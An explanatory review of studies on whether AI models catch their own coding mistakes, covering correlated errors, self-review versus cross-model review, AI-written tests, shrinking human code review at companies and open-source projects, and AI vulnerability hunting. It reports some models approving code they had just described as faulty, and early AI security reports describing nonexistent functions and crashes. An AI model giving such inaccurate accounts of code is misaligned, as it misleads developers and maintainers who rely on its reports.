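A model may review its own code poorly, because whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it.

Suppose a task has 100 places where a programmer could go wrong. The writer goes wrong in 30 of them, and the reviewer would also overlook a flaw in 30. If the reviewer's weak spots have nothing to do with the writer's, they coincide in about 9 places, and 9% of the places end up with an undetected flaw. If the two share exactly the same weak spots, all 30 flaws get through. Most real cases lie somewhere in between:

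**Share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)**

Here m is the share that each misses when working alone, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they coincide. With m at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, both miss 19.5%. The reviewer then finds only 35% of the flaws the writer left in the code, although it would find 70% of flaws spread evenly over the 100 places. So ρ matters as much as the reviewer's average skill.

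### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether that holds. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran every program on a million more.

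Twenty-three of the 27 programs gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The pair suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the flaws left in code that has passed its tests are mostly ones the next checker is also likely to miss.

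Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper claimed less than its critics feared. It covered one small program and concluded that several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that they are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake, which appeared in programs by different companies' models and in different languages, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the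 smallest circle that contains them. The two circles can differ greatly when the points lie almost in a line.

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But 56% of single programs never failed, compared with 68% of groups, and the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures. Voting eliminated mistakes that only one program made, including those of a program that failed 10,469 times, but the shared mistake remained whenever at least two members of a group had made it.

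### Models that agree on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the same effect on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

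Random guessing is too low a baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. This agreement still causes problems in practice, whatever its source. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the judge accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

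Newer results on a different subject look similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so models might make the same mistakes less often when they write code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible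 gain. Changing the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. However, one study counts identical wrong answers and the other counts failures on the same tests. Models that program well may also avoid the obvious mistakes that weaker models share, so the mistakes they still make are more individual. None of the 12 models was among the most capable of 2026, so it is unclear whether progress will make models better or worse at checking each other. Repeated attempts by one strong model did tend to fail on the same tests, especially those with unusual inputs such as the largest allowed value.

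### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

These experiments test whether two programs fail together. A reviewer has an easier job in one respect, because it is given the code and a direct question. Sun and colleagues found that agents could name about 70% of the vulnerabilities they had just copied. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a similar figure for flaws confirmed by a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions.

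In the main experiment, seven models each answered 500 security-sensitive programming prompts. The researchers' tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. For 1,055 programs, about 30% of the total, the solver also found a specific input that would trigger the flaw. In a typical case, C code reserves memory for *n* four-byte whole numbers. If the computer does the multiplication in 32 bits and *n* is 1,073,741,825, the total is too large to store and wraps around to 4, so the program reserves room for one number and then tries to write more than a billion.

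Such a proof shows that a dangerous value exists under the assumed arithmetic, but not that an attacker could supply it. Most modern computers would also do this particular multiplication in 64 bits, where it does not wrap around. Blain and Noiseux tested seven of the flaws, and six led to a crash or a working attack. The 30% is therefore better evidence than a warning from a pattern search, but it is probably too high as a rate of exploitable flaws. The prompts also came from areas where such flaws are common.

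The researchers tested self-review on programs from an earlier set, in which five models had each answered 50 prompts and the solver had proved flaws in 90 of the 250 programs. They gave 89 of the 90 back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as flawed (78.7%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Six conventional analysis tools had together caught only two of the 90.

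That is a high recall, but as in Sun and colleagues' test, the models reviewed no safe programs, so the experiment could not measure precision. No model reviewed another's code either, so the experiment did not test whether self-review was worse than outside review. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool flagged the programs.

The same knowledge helped the models little when they were writing code. Telling them to follow security best practices lowered the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Blain and Noiseux suggest that most C code on the internet omits the check for overflow, so models have learned to treat its absence as normal. A model asked to write a function would then write it the usual way, even if it could find the vulnerability when asked to look for one. The researchers did not test this explanation.

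Models also miss their own mistakes outside programming. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with the same errors either as their own output or as someone else's. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they did correct when the error came from outside. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the model's answer reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge but needed a prompt to use it. These tests covered tasks such as maths problems, and the size of the effects may differ for code.

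### Models that explain the mistake and approve it

A model asked to review code does not always use what it knows. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models to convert 60 short programs from the obsolete Python 2 to Python 3. Some contained traps, such as whole-number division. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2, which drops the remainder, but 2.5 in Python 3. A converted program that keeps the same division sign will run without an error but return different answers.

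The converted programs behaved differently from the originals in 39.7% of attempts on the 20 programs with traps of this kind, and in 7.0% of attempts on programs that needed no real conversion. The researchers then showed each model the original and its own conversion, without saying who had written the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models caught 179 (68%) of the 262 conversions that had silently changed the meaning of a trap program, and approved the other 83.

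The average hides large differences between models. Six of the 11 approved none of their faulty conversions. Three accounted for 70 of the 83 wrong approvals, including one that approved all 25 of its own faulty conversions. That model sometimes described the problem correctly before approving the code. In one case it wrote that the two versions of Python divide differently, then concluded, "Since the candidate code uses the same division operator, the behavior remains the same".

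Some of the models with perfect scores may simply reject too readily. The researchers also defined a change strictly, counting a result of 2.0 as different from 2. Without that rule, the rate of changed programs would have fallen from 39.7% to about 27%. A reviewer could reasonably have regarded some of those conversions as equivalent, but a model that treats 2 and 2.5 as the same answer is wrong with or without that rule. A firm that relies on self-review would need to test its own model on known mistakes, because neither a model's price nor its skill at conversion predicted how well it reviewed.

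Changing the reviewer might not help with the hardest cases. The 11 models tended to fail on the same programs, with an average correlation of 0.52 between their failure rates, and on a few division problems at least eight of them failed however the researchers phrased the request. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs would expose these errors without any reviewer.

### Tests that share the model's blind spots

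Developers also ask models to write tests. A test gives a clearer result than a review because the program either passes or fails, but the model has to choose the inputs and may not think of the ones its own code gets wrong. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took AI-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench, a programming-contest benchmark that uses models to generate tests, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

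The researchers then collected 1,840 problems with an average of about 37 incorrect human submissions each. When three open models wrote 50 tests per problem directly, the tests often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect submissions, and they caught all of them for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' mistakes resembled one another more than people's did, and tests built from model output missed human bugs much more often than model bugs.

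The models' tests also missed some of the models' own errors, since their solutions passed those tests far more often than the official tests. Relying on these tests could therefore be harmful even if AI wrote all the code. People still edit most code bases, so a team that replaced its human-written tests with AI-written ones could lose protection against its human programmers' mistakes.

More tests of the same kind add little. If *n* tests are correlated, their effective number is:

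**Effective tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

With a correlation of 0.1 between tests, 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and a million tests to no more than 10. If each independent test had a 20% chance of exposing a certain bug, the suite would find it about 89% of the time, no matter how many more tests it included. Ma and colleagues saw detection level off similarly when they added randomly generated inputs.

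A model wrote better tests when the researchers gave it correct and incorrect human solutions to learn from. Its tests then caught 90.6% of faulty submissions, although they caught every one for only a third of the problems. Records of past bugs could serve the same purpose in a company. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably write better tests, but they may still share blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

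### What a fresh session or a second model adds

A team can try to make a reviewer more independent by starting a new session, so that the model sees the code without the conversation that produced it, or by using another company's model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30 documents, and each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers were Opus 4.6 itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

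Reviewing in a new session made little difference by itself. Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the document, a gap that chance could explain. A second review in the original session scored worse, at 21.7%.

Adding a review by a different model helped more than adding a second review by the same model. One review by Opus 4.6 in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). If coverage and the rate of correct repair were both 0.9, that increase in recall would lower the share of escaping defects from 65% to 54%, enough to offset a rise of about a fifth in incoming defects.

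The two models were still far from independent. The Opus review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64, so independent reviewers would have found about 96 between them. GPT-5.4 may also simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 documents with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, but the difference was not statistically significant.

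The experiment has serious weaknesses. Song is its only author, and it has had no formal peer review, though one outside reader published comments on the first version. The records of the Opus reviews contain no original model output, so nobody can verify them. Song discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining runs vary widely, and pairing them differently gives results for the mixed reviews from 44.7% to 56.7%.

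All the documents were in Korean, but in the main comparison Opus wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English. The program that matched findings to planted errors looked partly for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Opus found. Because the errors were planted, the results are also weak evidence about whether a model overlooks mistakes it made without noticing. The second model's advantage came mainly from the tutorials. On the ten pieces of code, Opus scored higher than any other model when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session.

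*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) is more relevant to programming because the models reviewed and revised code containing their own real mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, each wrote solutions to programming problems and then reviewed both models' solutions.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
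| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

GPT-5.5 repaired many of its own mistakes, and review by Claude helped only a little more. Claude, which wrote better code, did not improve by reviewing its own work and did significantly worse after GPT-5.5 reviewed it. Review by a different model is therefore not always better than self-review, and a weaker reviewer can do harm if it is allowed to rewrite correct code. CRBugBench also found no advantage in combining different models over repeating the same one, although people wrote most of the code in that benchmark.

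On this evidence, a team gains most by choosing the strongest available reviewer, even if that model also wrote the code. A second model is worth adding if it reviews about as well as the first, but the team should expect much less benefit than if the two models made mistakes independently. Because GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs, the team should also rerun the tests after any change a reviewer makes. Reviewing in a fresh session is sensible because it takes almost no extra effort, though its measured benefit is small. Neither a second model nor a fresh session helps when the request itself is unclear. Ron and colleagues traced some of their agents' failures to a passage in the specification that allowed two ways of comparing angles, and a reviewer who reads the same passage has no better way to know which one the customer wanted.

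## How companies and open-source projects review the growing volume of AI-written code

Review benchmarks measure how many bugs a reviewer finds in the changes it reads. At a company, the number of bugs that get through also depends on how many changes arrive and whether anyone reads them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put AI's share of their new code at 75% or more, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer tripled in a year. The companies calculate these figures themselves and sell tools that write code, and the figures don't show how much of the code was needed. For software in general, *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million changes opened by agents each month as of June 2026.

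### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed independent record comes from a study by He and colleagues of a company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double the number of merged changes per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound rather than as typical. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

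Output doubled in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with further use. To separate AI's effect from other changes in those months, the researchers compared each developer with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. By that stricter comparison, AI raised output about 1.5-fold.

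Changes got larger, even though developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. After the mandate, changes that carried the company's AI label were about 56% larger than the rest, with a median of 66 lines against 41. Review agents miss more bugs in larger changes.

The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold while the volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table shows how the company handled the increase.

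| Share of changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the shift because the total was growing. If the earlier shares describe early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large. The number that received a written human comment rose by only about two thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers probably read each change less closely than before, since they had twice as many to read, although a silent approval may follow a careful reading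 that found nothing wrong.

AI-labelled changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, which the researchers take as a sign that reviewers engaged with them more.

Delays across the company grew through 2025 and then shrank because more changes received no written human comment. People did not review faster. Among changes with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose sharply. Late in the study, the company also began to let AI approve some changes automatically.

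### Why flat revert rates do not prove equal quality

Reverts did not become a larger share of changes, despite the thinner human review. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes reflected higher overall activity rather than more bugs in the AI-labelled changes. Adjusting for this activity reduced the difference in bug fixes to 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

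These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They are much weaker evidence that AI-written code under lighter review is as good as earlier code, because developers often fix a faulty line instead of reverting the whole change. Coding agents make these fixes quicker, so reverts could become rarer even as defects become more common.

The company's records contain weak evidence of this. At the April 2026 level of AI use, developers made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix changes per person as before, and 1.8 times as many changes overall. By these estimates, bug fixes grew from about 14% of changes to about 20%. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Some of the growth may also come from how they classified changes, because they relied largely on titles, which AI writes in a more uniform style than people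 do.

The revert rate has technical weaknesses too. It counts reverts without linking each one to the change it undid, so in a growing company it compares past mistakes with today's larger number of changes. The number of changes at this company grew by roughly 9% a month, so if reverts typically came a month after the mistake, the rate would look about 8% too low, which could hide a slight worsening. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes, at least before the label covered most of the company's work.

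Other harms, such as code becoming harder to maintain as agents replace human reviewers, would take longer to appear than the week or two the researchers checked.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the code its own model wrote

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI reviewer that checks every code change inside OpenAI. By October 2025, the reviewer also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

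The team first tested how much context an AI reviewer needs. Human judges assessed the reviewer's comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A version of the model trained specifically for review did better still.

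The team then chose to give up some recall in order to raise precision, on the ground that developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They express the value of a comment as follows:

**Value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose a warning about a real bug saves an hour, takes five minutes to check, and loses the equivalent of another ten minutes in time and trust if it is wrong. The comment is worth making if it is at least 21% likely to be correct. A correct comment about a misspelt word might save two minutes but take five to check, so the reviewer should leave it out. This policy lowers r, the share of defects found, in the formula for escaped defects, but is meant to raise f, the share that someone repairs.

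OpenAI also compared reviews of human-written changes with reviews of changes written entirely by its agent, Codex. The reviewer commented on 36% of the Codex changes, and authors altered the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The gap may mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on AI-written code, or that people are less willing to act on comments about code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues regard the two rates as similar and conclude that the reviewer has not become meaningfully weaker on the model's own code.

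Their other experiment is less reassuring. They collected problems that an earlier review model had found in OpenAI's own code and people had confirmed, then measured how many the newer reviewer also found. It caught a large share of the severe ones using a small fraction of the computing that had gone into writing the code. But it consistently found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code, and that share fell faster for Codex's code when the reviewer had less time to reason.

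This is close to the missing test of whether review agents find AI's mistakes as easily as people's, and it suggests that they do not. The writer and the reviewer were versions of the same model, so the model may overlook its own kind of mistake, or Codex's code may be harder for anyone to check. The test also includes only problems that an earlier reviewer could find, so recall on all problems would probably be lower for both AI-written and human-written code.

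The team adds that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, but it publishes no figures for this. It also warns that developers may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### What Anthropic's findings per change can show

Anthropic uses a group of AI agents to review nearly every code change its engineers propose. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check each other's reports to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs customers $15 to $25, five to eight times the average cost of an Opus 5 review in CRBugBench. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

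Anthropic reports that 54% of changes now receive substantive review comments, up from 16% before the system. Many more authors therefore have a specific criticism to answer, but people aren't necessarily reading more code, because the agents write comments themselves.

The system reported at least one problem in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems per change. For changes with fewer than 50 lines, it reported a problem in 31%, with an average of 0.5. These figures don't show that the system works especially well on large changes, because recall, the share of real defects it finds, also depends on how many defects the changes contained. If the average large change had ten defects and all 7.5 reports were correct, recall would be 75%. If it had thirty, the same 7.5 reports would give a recall of 25%.

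The number of findings per line gives some reason for doubt. Small changes, all under 50 lines, had at least 10 findings per 1,000 lines, while large changes, all over 1,000 lines, had at most 7.5. Large changes may contain fewer defects per line because they often include repetitive or automatically generated code, or the agents may miss more when they have more to read, as they did in CRBugBench. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to trace bugs found after release back to the reviewed changes.

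Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. Precision could still be lower than 99%, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. At OpenAI, authors changed the code after about 53% of all the reviewer's comments. That figure may understate precision, because an author may agree with a comment but decide the problem isn't worth fixing. The two companies' tools could therefore be about equally precise.

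Individual cases show that the system can find bugs that people would miss. In one, a single-line change to a live service would have broken its login checks. Edits like this usually get quick approval, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the bug. In TrueNAS, a storage system, the agents found an older bug, next to the code under review, that silently erased stored encryption keys. Anthropic chose these examples to promote a product, so they don't show how often the system finds such bugs.

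### Why Faros sees a sharper decline

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found much worse results. Faros sells software that tracks engineering work, and the report uses two years of records from 22,000 developers at its customers. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most. In the quarters with the most AI use, bugs per developer were 54% higher and 31.3% more changes merged without any review. Churn, which Faros defines as lines deleted divided by lines added, was 861% higher.

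Incidents per change (failures in software already in use) rose by 242.7%, according to Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash*, a web summary of the same research. Bugs per change rose by 28%.

He and colleagues found no such deterioration, but their findings partly agree with Faros's. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at the company with the mandate, and bugs per developer rose 1.54-fold among Faros's customers, which suggests that the number of visible problems grew in both settings. The findings conflict on whether problems grew faster or slower than changes did, and several differences between the studies could explain this.

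- **What they count.** He and colleagues had no data on incidents. A company can revert a steady share of its changes while the remaining mistakes cause more failures, so both results could be true.
- **What they compare.** Nearly every team used more AI as time passed, so Faros is largely comparing earlier quarters with later ones. A team that improved its monitoring in the meantime, or used AI to file more bug reports, would appear to have more defects.
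- **What they publish.** Faros reports only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use. A measure that stayed flat, as reverts did in the other study, would not appear in the report.
- **How much AI review they include.** AI agents reviewed 25% of changes among Faros's customers and about 84% at the company with the mandate. If automated review catches many defects, this could account for part of the gap, but neither study tested the idea.

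Churn is the weakest of Faros's warnings. A team that used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 96. Developers might be discarding bad AI code soon after accepting it, or they might be using AI to replace old systems they never had time to clean up. Faros acknowledges that its data cannot show which.

The rise in unreviewed changes is also hard to interpret. Faros doesn't give the starting share, so the increase could be from 30% to 39% or from 3% to 4%. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed changes rather than their share, part of it reflects greater volume, because merged changes per developer rose by 16.2%. Treude and Baltes add that a review held in a conversation with a coding agent leaves no comments on the change itself. If teams moved their reviews into such conversations, Faros's measure would rise even with every change reviewed. Researchers do not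 yet know how much review happens this way.

The rise in incidents is harder to dismiss, because incidents matter most to users and the company study had no data on them. But Faros sells tools for managing the problem it describes, and its comparison cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes over the same period. Its figures justify looking for incident data elsewhere, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many defects AI causes.

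### Review in open-source projects

Researchers can examine the review records of public projects directly, but their results vary widely depending on how they count. *Comprehension Audits* analysed merged changes in 2,135 public repositories, 1,278 from AI developers and the rest from AI projects at larger organisations. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

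People reviewed about 80% of changes without visible signs of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight, so it probably reflects how projects treat a few prolific authors more than how they treat AI code.

Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, a pace that suggests automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, or about 40% when the researchers followed a fixed set of projects. In early 2024 the rate was about 50%.

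Even where people still reviewed, comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying the two gives 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments per contributor as before, so written feedback grew much less than the code did. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of changes. The pattern resembles the one at the company with the mandate, where the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month however many arrived.

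In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents made to popular projects in the AIDev dataset. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

This does not mean that people let 61% of agents' work through unread, because Duma and colleagues counted any change without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. Their sample also included unmerged changes, and maintainers can close an unwanted change without commenting.

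In projects that had changes from both agents and people, 28.9% of agents' changes and 34.5% of human changes had no recorded review, and about 30% of each had some human involvement. The overall figure of 61% is so high because about 74% of agents' changes in the other projects had no recorded review. Some of those projects may have only one developer, who works with an agent and has nobody else to ask for a review.

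About a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% of those on human-written changes. Simply counting comments would therefore overstate how closely people examine agents' code.

Human review of agents' work has also become more common since July 2025, when the AIDev data ends. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected longer histories from public projects and found that more than half of agents' merged changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the level for human-written changes, about 14%. People seem to have merged agents' code freely at first and then become more careful.

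For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The corresponding figure for human changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get independent review more often than human changes if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a trend in such data can change direction depending on which defensible definition is chosen.

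### Whether AI review helps people keep up

Newman and colleagues tested whether developers who use automated review more find it easier to keep up, as they should if it relieves the pressure. In July and August 2026, they surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered the question about keeping up with reviews, 56% said it had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier.

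None of the four measures of AI review that the researchers tested was associated with less difficulty in reviewing code. Developers who had personally used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. Interviews suggest that difficulty leads developers to use AI, rather than the reverse. One developer, for example, built a review agent after realising that reviewing could fill an eight-hour day. The survey also had few people for comparison, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review and 93% had seen an AI tool comment on changes they were reviewing. Even a real benefit might therefore have been hard to detect.

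Developers nonetheless liked the tools. Among those asked about the effects, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Developers could still remain overloaded if each review gets easier but the number of reviews grows faster. These figures also reflect developers' opinions and don't measure how many bugs they caught.

Some of the extra difficulty came from the changes themselves. Nearly half of respondents (47%) said that they had to review a change that was too large at least half the time. While 40% said that subtly incorrect code had become more common, 26% said it had become less common, and 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. Descriptions had improved, however. Only 20% said that they lacked the necessary context more often than before, and 47% said less often. Fluent but incorrect descriptions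 can still mislead reviewers, as they did some of the agents in CRBugBench.

The strategies developers rated most helpful included company support for review, such as time and better documentation, and having authors check their own work before requesting review. In the formula for escaped defects, more careful authors lower d, the number of defects that reach review, which helps even when reviewers have no spare time.

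Some projects instead restrict which contributions they accept. Treude and Baltes examined 50 articles, policies and announcements about how projects are adapting, and restrictions were the response projects had most often put into practice. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its own maintainers. The Rust programming language project had 1,281 changes waiting when it set out its rules for AI-generated code. It now accepts such code only if the author discloses it and has arranged it in advance, and only for noncritical parts of the software.

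Others want to change what reviewers look at. Fourteen of the documents proposed sorting changes by risk so that people read the most dangerous ones first. The company Zed has gone further with Delta, a tool in which developers write and review changes inside conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta's own code this way. None of the documents measured whether these or any other new methods help people find more defects.

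## AI searches for security flaws in existing software

Reviewing new changes can stop a flaw from entering a code base. Developers can also use a model to search long-used software for vulnerabilities that every earlier check missed. Success there is hard to dismiss as an artifact of the test, because the programs are large, old and real. But nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so researchers usually measure the share of reported flaws that are real (precision) and not the share of real flaws that the model finds (recall).

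### Invented reports, then a contest with planted flaws

The first security reports that people wrote with AI were often made up. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations, kept examples. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) debunks one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened.

The first well-known success came in November 2024, when Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. This showed that an agent could find a real flaw in well-tested software, but not how many others it missed.

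The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, could measure that because the organisers planted known flaws in copies of real open-source programs. According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better at spotting security*, teams used language models to build systems that examined millions of lines of code. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help. DARPA reported that they found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43. A year earlier, the semi-finalists had found 37%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

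In the formula for escaped defects, this puts recall above 0.75 and the repair rate at about 0.8. Both numbers pool the results of all seven systems, so they overstate what any single system achieved. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

A single model working on natural flaws did much worse at the time. On CyberGym, a benchmark that uses real projects, Claude Sonnet 4 found a new vulnerability in about 2% of attempts and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, in 5%. With repeated attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities in more than a third of the projects. A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap, since eight independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

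By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. This is Anthropic's own count, reported in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic began a far larger search in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release to the public. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video toolkit FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers have fixed both flaws.

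Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that in the first weeks, about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Outsiders can't check most of these counts because Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to install fixes.

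Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these candidates as every distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then assessed 1,752 of those.

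- They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real.
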